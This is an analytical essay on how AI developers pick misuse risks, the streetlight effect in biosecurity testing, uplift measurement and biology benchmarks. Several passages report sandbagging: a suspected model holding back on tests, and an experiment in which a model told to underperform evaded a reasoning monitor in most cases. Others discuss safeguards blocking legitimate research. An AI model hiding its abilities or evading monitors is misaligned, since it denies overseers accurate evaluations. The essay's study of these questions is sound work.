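# Biological Uplift, Measurability and the Streetlight Effect in AI Misuse Safeguards

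## How developers decide which misuse risks to guard against

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that can help a student through a chemistry degree or a programmer through a security audit can also help someone who means harm. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. It is distinct from accidents and from a model acting against its own operators. Developers concentrate on misuse that could end in catastrophe, above all help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some also include mass persuasion.

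Biology is prominent among the misuse risks that developers guard against. Anthropic designed its stronger set of safeguards largely with chemical and biological weapons in mind, and the first two danger levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both concern these weapons. Biology may get so much effort because the danger there is greatest, or because it is the danger that developers can test and report. The second explanation is called the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

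### From a named risk to a safeguard

Developers set out their approach in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and to explain how they define and assess its thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

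Developers first identify risk areas through threat modelling. With the help of specialists, they work out who might do harm, by what route, and where a model would make a difference. OpenAI names three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes these as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards" and lists measurability among the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI left out persuasion, which it handles through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

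Of the twelve policies that METR compared, eleven list biological weapons or a wider class that includes them, and eleven list cyberattacks or malware. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion. These lists do not show how developers divide staff and money among the risks.

For each area, a developer then sets a capability threshold in advance and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches that level of ability. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,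 Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still applied both levels to the models it released that November. Google DeepMind has its own thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and added a lower tier in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner.

Developers have to decide what evidence would show that a model has reached such a level. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show this, and it relies instead on a general demand for strong arguments. By contrast, the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers.

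*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the common methods of testing for misuse risks. The least demanding is a comparison with an older model. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may stop there. A more thorough test focuses on a bottleneck, a step that experts believe holds attackers back. In biology, the usual example is skill in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments. The most demanding method is a simulation in which novices attempt a long portion of a task that stands in for the attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Developers can move to more demanding tests when the simpler ones no longer reassure them, although in practice they often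 run several kinds at once.

Test results seldom settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so people have to judge. In its system card for GPT-5 (the report published with a model on its tests and safeguards), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this uncertainty led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, though it kept testing the model and had not yet classified it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board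 can oversee these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Anthropic had the same difficulty in biology. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that the company's available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which was one reason it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Outside testing does not always resolve the doubt. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi found conflicting biology results in the system card for OpenAI's models of November 2026. Scores on some of OpenAI's own tests were slightly lower than the previous model's. Among outside firms, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI classified the models as High. thezvi suspects that the more capable of the two recognised the tests and held back. This is a guess, but it would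 explain the pattern.

Once a developer has decided which risks to guard against, it usually adds safeguards in layers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scan what users type and what the main model writes, and can stop an answer partway through. Developers also monitor accounts afterwards. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) describes a cheap model that screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, with human reviewers for the hard cases. Developers make exceptions through vetted access, relaxing some of the filters after checking who a customer is and what the work is for.

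These safeguards miss some dangerous requests and block some legitimate work. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's systems blocked most of a set of requests about biological weapons and poisons but let some answers through. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not adopt much stricter filters because they would have shut out health researchers and other scientists. It faced the same trade-off in cybersecurity. When OpenAI tightened its refusals for the November 2026 models, it acknowledged that it was restricting some legitimate research on software flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Developers' initial choice of risk areas therefore affects ordinary users as well as attackers.

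### What "measuring the risk" can mean

Much of the argument about biology depends on uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what they could do with other available tools. Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf with a cookbook, a search engine and as many videos as they like, and sixty succeed. Another hundred beginners have the same resources plus a chatbot, and sixty-six succeed. The chatbot's uplift is six more successes per hundred beginners, even if it can answer any question about sourdough and every successful baker credits it.

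Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform without it. For the bakers, U is 66/60, or 1.1. A ratio lets researchers compare quite different tasks, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 15% to 75%. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag, because the model would have given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, though, H may be zero only because the researchers tested too few people.

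The comparison also depends on what counts as an available tool. Vaccaro and colleagues mean openly available documents, search engines and ordinary software. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. A baseline fixed in the past tends to give a larger uplift figure than a comparison with what anyone can download today. The result also depends on whether researchers measure novice uplift, which is help to people with little training in a field, or expert uplift, which is help to people who already have the skill, because a model could provide a good deal of one and hardly any of the other.

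When people talk about measuring the risk, they sometimes mean uplift, but often they mean a capability score, which is a model's result on a set of test tasks with no human user involved. Infobae reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, the larger of the November 2026 models used known browser flaws to run code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for its predecessor. Developers can run such tests quickly and repeat them for each new model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building up its automated tests because it now improved its models more often, and that experts would check whether those tests measured the right things.

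Uplift takes longer to establish because it requires human participants and a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial can take months, while models change from week to week. They reviewed the existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticize them for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, and then have to show that success at the proxy predicts success at the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues would like to use regression to forecast uplift from benchmark scores and keep human trials for spot checks. That might save a lot of time, but someone would first have to run enough good trials to fit the equation, and it might not hold for a new kind of model.

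A harm estimate is a judgement of how much damage a capability would cause in the world, given how many people want to misuse it, what else they would need, and who might stop them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the possibility of misuse also depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. No single experiment can provide all this information. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that try to estimate the overall level of risk from capabilities, threats and safeguards together. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

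A model can do very well on the test tasks and change little in the world. Suppose a model answers every question in a written locksmith's exam. A clumsy would-be burglar who consults it opens only a few more locks than he would have with a manual and some videos. The model has a perfect capability score but gives him only slight uplift. If most burglars in his town climb in through open windows, and the houses worth robbing have alarms, the number of burglaries barely changes. Conversely, a model that writes only passable letters would score poorly as an author, yet it could do a great deal of damage if a passable letter was all that thousands of fraudsters lacked.

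Developers base their thresholds on different quantities. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, which is a form of uplift. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which requires an estimate of harm. But the quickest evidence to obtain before a release is usually a capability score. A developer that relies on this score has to make assumptions about users, and then about the world, before it can say that a model has reached either threshold.

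## What the streetlight effect claims

The streetlight effect is named after a joke in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight, though he admits to a policeman that he probably lost them in the park. The joke goes back at least to the 1920s, and in 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought it into the social sciences as "the principle of the drunkard's search". *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) describes the effect as a psychological bias that influences what scientists choose to study.

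The streetlight effect means searching, or spending effort, where observation is easiest instead of where the thing sought is most likely to be. The term applies only if the searcher chose the place because it is easy to see there and a better place to look exists. It therefore doesn't apply to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he dropped them there, or to one who searches the park where he probably lost them and fails to find them.

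David Freedman gave a deadly example in Discover in 2010. In the early 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats were most likely to survive, so drugs that suppressed irregular beats seemed an obvious treatment and became standard care. Doctors could see at once whether a patient's heartbeat had steadied, but to learn whether the drugs saved lives they had to follow many patients for months.

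A trial that began in 1987 did this. Patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress were given either the drugs or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. Freedman puts the drugs' death toll at about 56,000 patients a year. He also writes that patients on the drugs were a third as likely to survive, which can't be right for this trial, since more than nine in ten survived in both groups.

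Convenience may not be the whole explanation. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how the drugs won approval. The American drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether trials should measure deaths or only the suppression of beats. Drug companies supported the cardiologist who led the panel, and most of the speakers favoured the industry's position. The panel chose beat suppression, which was cheaper to study, although several of the regulator's staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee an effective treatment. If Holman is right, people with a financial interest helped to choose the easy measure. The same suspicion can arise about AI developers, who design many of their own tests.

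### How good data can narrow a search

The cardiologists trusted a misleading proxy. According to Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), a search can also go wrong when the data are accurate and everyone reasons well. Their economics working paper, *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, has not been peer reviewed.

The argument starts with a mathematical model in which several people choose among projects of unknown value. A project pays a low amount L, a medium amount M or a high amount H. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In each of two periods, people take turns picking a project, and at the end everyone learns what the chosen projects paid. Any number of people can pick the same project, and each gets the full amount.

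If nobody knows anything at the start, people spread out, because this gives them the most information for the second period. With at least as many people as projects, they try everything and then all move to the best one. Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that a particular project is medium. A person who tries an unknown project instead gives up, on average,

M − (pL × L + pM × M + pH × H)

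in the first period, where pL, pM and pH are the probabilities of the three payoffs. In return she has a probability pH of finding a high project, which would pay her H − M more in the second period. If the loss is greater than pH × (H − M), she does better to stay with the medium project. Everyone else reasons in the same way, so nobody explores and nobody finds a high project.

Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example with five people and five projects. A low project is worth 0, a medium one 6 and a high one 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. An unknown project is therefore worth 3.6 on average. If data reveal a medium project, anyone who explores another one gives up an average of 2.4 in the first period for a 20% chance of earning 9 more in the second, an expected gain of only 1.8. Nobody explores, and each person earns 12 over the two periods. Without the data, each would have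 earned about 14.6 on average, and the group would have found a high project about two times in three.

The explorer bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. If one person finds a high project, all five can switch to it, so her exploring is worth 5 × 1.8 = 9 to the group and costs her only 2.4. So each person would rather somebody else explored.

Data on a low-value project don't cause this problem, because people avoid that project and try the others. Data on a high-value project also end the search, but only because the group has found what it was looking for. The problem also depends on how rare high-value projects are. If they are extremely rare, the group is right to settle for the medium-value one, and if they are common, people look for them anyway.

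In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment, with a plan registered in advance, to test whether real people behave like this. They recruited 180 people, mainly students, to look for gems in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Players chose a mountain, saw what the group had found, and chose again. In some rounds, everyone saw the contents of one mountain before the start. The main comparison covers 480 rounds in which players could share a mountain without losing anything.

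| What players saw at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Diamond found, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 73% | 100% |
| A topaz | 89% | 75% | 100% |
| A ruby | 45% | 68% | 46% |
| A diamond | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Groups that saw a ruby earned more than uninformed groups in the first period but lost more than this advantage in the second. More risk-averse players were also less likely to leave the ruby. Still, the groups explored 45% of the unknown mountains, while the mathematical model predicts they would explore none. The experimenters chose payoffs that create the trap, so their results show that people tend to fall into it, but not how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

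They turned to genetics for that, using a database of published links between genes and diseases from 1980 to 2019. They sorted the links into low, medium and high value by the strength of the evidence, and compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with diseases whose best link was low. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. Researchers concentrated on that gene, and the one that actually causes the disease emerged only in 1999. The early leads for Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

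In the abstract, Hoelzemann and colleagues report that diseases with early promising targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs. In their full sample, however, the difference was 10.5 points, and it was about 16 only among the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists. When they reran the analysis on an older version of the database, the gap shrank to 5 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The direction was the same each time, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

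A comparison like this also doesn't establish whether the early lead caused the delay. To investigate this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that human genes are cheaper to study if mice have a version of them, so scientists tend to study those genes earlier. Diseases for which more of these genes happen to be medium candidates had fewer breakthroughs, less exploration and longer delays. This is good support for a causal effect, and it is close to the original joke because scientists looked first where research was cheaper. The size of the estimate, 60 points, is less informative because the comparison group includes diseases that already had their breakthrough before 2000.

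Competition weakens the effect. In further rounds of the experiment, where a mountain paid only the first three players who chose it, a ruby still cut exploration by about 20 points but no longer reduced earnings. When a mountain paid only the first player, the ruby had no effect on exploration or discoveries, because everyone had to spread out anyway. In genetics, the effect was not significant among the diseases with the most scientists, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

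In this kind of competition, people do worse if they follow the crowd. AI developers compete hard for customers, but a company can copy a rival's biology tests and benefit from them just as much. So commercial rivalry would probably do little to draw developers towards neglected risks, unless a company gained something by being the first to study one.

### Goodhart, McNamara and workers with several tasks

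People often mention the streetlight effect alongside other measurement problems, such as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies this concern to tests of language models. The streetlight effect can occur even when a measure is perfectly accurate, because the measure can still lead people to look in the wrong place.

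The McNamara fallacy is making decisions on quantitative evidence alone. It is named after the American defence secretary who tracked the Vietnam War through statistics. A developer could avoid this fallacy by listening carefully to its specialists' judgement, but still show the streetlight effect if it hired specialists only in biology.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that a worker with several tasks may neglect those the employer can't measure if the employer pays for results on the others. This helps explain why firms pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output. The worker in their model responds to pay and may know that the neglected tasks matter, whereas the drunk in the streetlight story isn't responding to an employer's incentives.

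### When it makes sense to look under the light

Searching where the light is good is often sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the drunk's keys are under the streetlight, where he would certainly find them within two minutes. There is an 80% chance that they are in the park, where an hour's search in the dark would give him an even chance of finding them if they were there. Searching under the streetlight gives him a 20% chance of success in two minutes, or ten percentage points a minute. Searching the park gives him a 40% chance in an hour, or less than one point a minute. He should therefore start under the streetlight, and his mistake is to stay there instead of going to the park when he hasn't found the keys after two minutes.

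Noam Chomsky used the joke to describe science in general, which in his view has no choice but to look where the light is. This is a fair defence of researchers who have no way to study anything else, but a weaker one if they could spend some of their time developing better methods.

Geneticists who began with genes shared by mice could defend staying with the familiar on the grounds that it made the search easier. They could also doubt that a better gene existed, since some diseases have no single strong genetic cause and a medium candidate may be the best there is. To test this second explanation, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases closely related to one with a known strong gene, where scientists had more reason to expect another. Exploration still fell after a medium discovery. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, those with an early medium discovery had also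 waited longer for it.

A third defence is that what researchers learn from a medium gene for one disease helps with another. But Hoelzemann and colleagues found that a medium gene for one disease was only slightly more likely than a low one to turn out to be a breakthrough for a related disease. Their test would not detect less direct benefits, however, such as a new laboratory method.

AI developers can make all of these arguments for biology. Automated tests are cheap to run, and a biological catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth looking for. A team that learns to run careful trials in biology, with novices and a comparison group, could use much of that skill to study cyberattacks or persuasion.

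### The claim about AI safeguards

Critics have applied the streetlight idea to AI safety. John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke and directs it at research on giving AI systems the right goals. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a PhilTech Talks abstract, criticises testing language models by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations, on the grounds that the greater danger comes from AI agents that can act.

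Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, come closer to addressing where developers put their effort. They suggest that companies and academics favour threats that are tangible and promise quick progress. They also cite regulation, commercial incentives and the industry's influence on universities, but say that the list rests heavily on their own perception. They argue that the field overlooks addiction to chatbots and the loss of human skills. They count both biological weapons and cyberattacks among the threats that already get attention, so their argument doesn't explain why a developer would favour one over the other.

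The claim about biology is more specific, and it has three premises:

1. Biological risk is easier to measure than persuasion or cyber risk.
2. This ease raises effort on biology beyond what expected harm warrants, where expected harm means the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.
3. The resulting allocation protects people less well than a different use of the same effort would.

All three have to hold. Biology could be the easiest risk to measure and still get no more effort than it deserves.

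Whether biology is easier to measure depends on what the developer is measuring. Researchers mostly produce the evidence that is easiest to collect. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of published papers, found that 93.8% of AI safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people. If biology's only advantage were a better supply of automated tests, models would be easy to score, but the risk could still be as hard to measure as any other. The premise that biology is easier to measure would gain support if biology tests predicted what people can do in a wet lab, and if different testers reached the same conclusion about the same model. It would lose support if cyber or persuasion tests did better on equivalent measures, or if developers regularly finished their biology tests without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold.

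One sign of that difficulty is that Anthropic described its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", as Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* addresses the objection that biology benchmarks leave out the obstacles that real attackers face. It agrees that trials with people would give the strongest evidence, but defends benchmarks as weaker evidence that is still useful.

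The premise about effort is harder to test because it concerns the reasons for a decision. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, call biological risk a major focus of AI governance, but a large share of attention does not prove bias if the danger is also large. A study of PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers, shows how a raw count can mislead. According to Digital Scholarship's *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments*, free-to-read journals were 33% more common on the site than in scientific publishing as a whole. Critics seemed to be targeting the papers they could access most easily, but the effect disappeared once the researchers normalised the figures.

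For AI, the corresponding step is to compare effort with expected harm, but nobody can calculate expected harm with much confidence. Evidence about when and why developers chose their priorities may therefore be more useful. The premise would be supported if a developer dropped a risk it considered serious because it had no good test for it, or expanded its work on a risk soon after a good test appeared, with no new reason to think the danger had grown. Evidence that developers made biology a priority before they had good tests, or spent heavily on other dangers they could barely measure, would count against it. Legal duties or commercial interests might also explain the pattern, as they may have done with the heart drugs.

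Even if developers favour biology because they can measure it, people may be no worse off. The last premise needs evidence that moving some staff or money from biology to another risk would prevent more harm than it allowed. A developer might show, for instance, that another round of biology tests no longer changes its safeguards, while a known weakness in its cyber defences goes unrepaired for lack of staff. The premise would fail if extra spending on persuasion or cyber risks added little protection, or if the money spent on biology would not otherwise have gone to safety. It would also fail if safeguards that developers first built for biology, such as classifiers and account monitoring, stopped other kinds of misuse about as well as purpose-built ones.

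## Knowledge tests and the boundaries of the biological topic

A developer can test a model's knowledge of biology in days. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, had access to OpenAI's unreleased GPT-5.5 for one week when it assessed the model in April 2026. That week it ran four sets of questions and two sets of longer computer tasks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. Most of the expense of a question set comes at the start, when specialists write the questions and other specialists sit the test to provide a human score. After that, a computer can put the same questions to every new model and mark the answers.

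Question sets of this kind are called benchmarks. In June 2025, Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, analysed eight developers' tests for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, about half at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. They were also the only tests whose results outsiders could easily compare between companies and over time.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

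The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio built it, and the major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Virologists with doctorates or studying for one wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. The questions were meant to test knowledge that matters in the laboratory but is hard to find with a web search. SecureBio chose methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out general laboratory technique and openly hazardous material.

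Each question describes an experiment in detail, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements about it. The test-taker has to pick every true statement and no false one, and gets nothing for a partly correct answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Someone who ticks statements at random therefore has only a one in 16 chance of getting a question with four statements right, and about a one in a thousand chance with ten.

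SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists to provide the human score. They averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. The strict marking explains much of this, so the low score doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own experiments. If every question had six statements and an expert judged each one correctly 78% of the time, her chance of getting all six right would be 0.78⁶, or about 22%, assuming for simplicity that her mistakes were independent. On the same assumptions, a model that scored 56% would judge about 91% of the statements correctly and make fewer than half as many mistakes as the expert.

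GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, outscored all earlier models on three of SecureBio's benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

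A score also depends on how many questions the model refuses to answer. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, but Astra's safety training made it refuse some. OpenAI therefore also publishes an upper bound on what the model can do, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. For Astra this was 63.11%. In another SecureBio test, on dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, which left almost nothing to score.

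Refusals can change a model's score on a knowledge test. In October 2026, OpenAI offered approved laboratories GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Astra and no extra training, but declines fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) compares the two on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Astra got 63.3% right and Rosalind 78.3%, a difference of nine questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Astra scored higher, with 90% to Rosalind's 85%, presumably because Astra had refused some questions that it would have got wrong. Depending on refusals and how they were counted, the same model scored from 63% to 90%, a range that includes OpenAI's warning level of 80% for this test.

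Smaller details of the set-up also affect scores. OpenAI lowered Astra's result on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

A model might also hold back on purpose, as thezvi suspects a later version of Astra did. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on 400 questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its knowledge when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

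### Why the questions have to get harder

Those 400 questions came from an older benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

Another early benchmark, LAB-Bench, comes from the research organisation FutureHouse and tests whether a model could be a useful assistant to biologists. In one part, ProtocolQA, the researchers put mistakes into published laboratory protocols and asked how to correct them. Ho and Berg question what this measures, since an attacker could read the correct protocol.

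In early 2023, AI models mostly scored below human experts on biology benchmarks. By June 2025 they had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, scoring so close to the maximum that the results barely showed which models were better. Of the three benchmarks developers used most, only VCT still left much room for higher scores.

The multiple-choice format may have made the older tests too easy, because models can evidently pick the right answer from a list more often than they can produce it themselves. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to write its own answer, and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. A scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Astra, which is more than a year newer than the models that saturated LAB-Bench, scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct.

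*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models. Recent models had improved mainly on the difficult tasks, which in theory are the ones relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks can therefore understate progress, because it includes many that every good model already gets right.

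SecureBio has responded with harder tests. One has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Two others cover molecular biology methods and the pathogens that an expert panel considered most worrying. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on all of them, except one person who had answered only two questions. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High threshold because models may have saturated them, and it has already replaced two of the three it used for Critical. Knowledge tests are cheap to run, but developers have to keep paying experts to write new ones if they want to keep learning from them.

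### A topic with borders

Biology is also convenient to test because governments and scientists identified its dangerous areas long before AI developers needed that information. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, and the United States keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under special rules. Test designers can start from such lists or ask experts to draw one up, as SecureBio did for its pathogen test.

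Developers' thresholds also specify an actor and an outcome. The table compares OpenAI's two biological thresholds, as the Astra system card describes them, with the one Anthropic applied in 2025, as Ho and Berg describe it.

| Threshold | Who would do harm | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Create known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
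| Anthropic, 2025 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's 2025 threshold are similar. Both concern people with little training, and both require the help to be substantial, which OpenAI words as "meaningful" and Anthropic as "significant". But Anthropic's explicitly includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's refers only to creating the threat. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2), much as OpenAI separates High from Critical.

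The companies in the Frontier Model Forum have also worked towards common thresholds. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite the Forum when they write that there appears to be more consensus on thresholds for chemical and biological misuse than for many other topics.

This consensus is one reason STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, began with chemistry and biology. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on it. It asks a developer to explain which threat a test relates to, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many questions the test has, how the answers were scored, which safeguards were switched on, and how well people did on the same test. It covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet every requirement with a poor test.

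McCaslin and colleagues also justify their choice on the grounds that specialists in national security and law enforcement have studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents thoroughly. They started with benchmarks because these are common in developers' reports. None of these reasons is that biology is the greatest danger. The choice fits the streetlight pattern but is easy to defend, because a new standard is best tried out where people already agree on the basics. McCaslin and colleagues also think extending the standard to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward.

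### From a score to a danger

Ho and Berg argue that low scores on biology benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little to the risk. A high score is harder to interpret, because benchmarks almost always leave out complications of real work. They conclude that the tests of mid-2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but couldn't rule it out.

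They also found that developers disclosed too little about many of their other tests for anyone to interpret the results. For example, in a trial where people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon, Anthropic set a warning level at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the warning level was 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%. Anthropic's system card did not give the range. Developers may have good reason to hide details that would help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubt that the range of a scale would. They add that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport their findings, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions.

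Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten such tests for Claude Opus 4. Public benchmarks such as WMDP were available to all eight, so access to an inexpensive test was evidently not enough to make a company report results.

A more basic objection is that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Peppin and colleagues call for analysing the whole chain, from a malicious intention through an idea and a design to a living organism and its release. Information helps mainly at the early stages. The later stages need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

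The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, so a large improvement at one stage can still leave the overall chance small. If an attempt has three stages with chances of 20%, 5% and 10%, it succeeds one time in a thousand. A model that raises the chance at the first stage from 20% to 80% quadruples the risk to four in a thousand, but nearly every attempt still fails. A test of the first stage alone would detect this improvement but would not measure the chances at the other two.

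Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated because it rested on studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but their argument about the chain has held up better. Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, was still addressing the same problem in late summer 2026, in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. He reviewed hundreds of papers, and his main theme is how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

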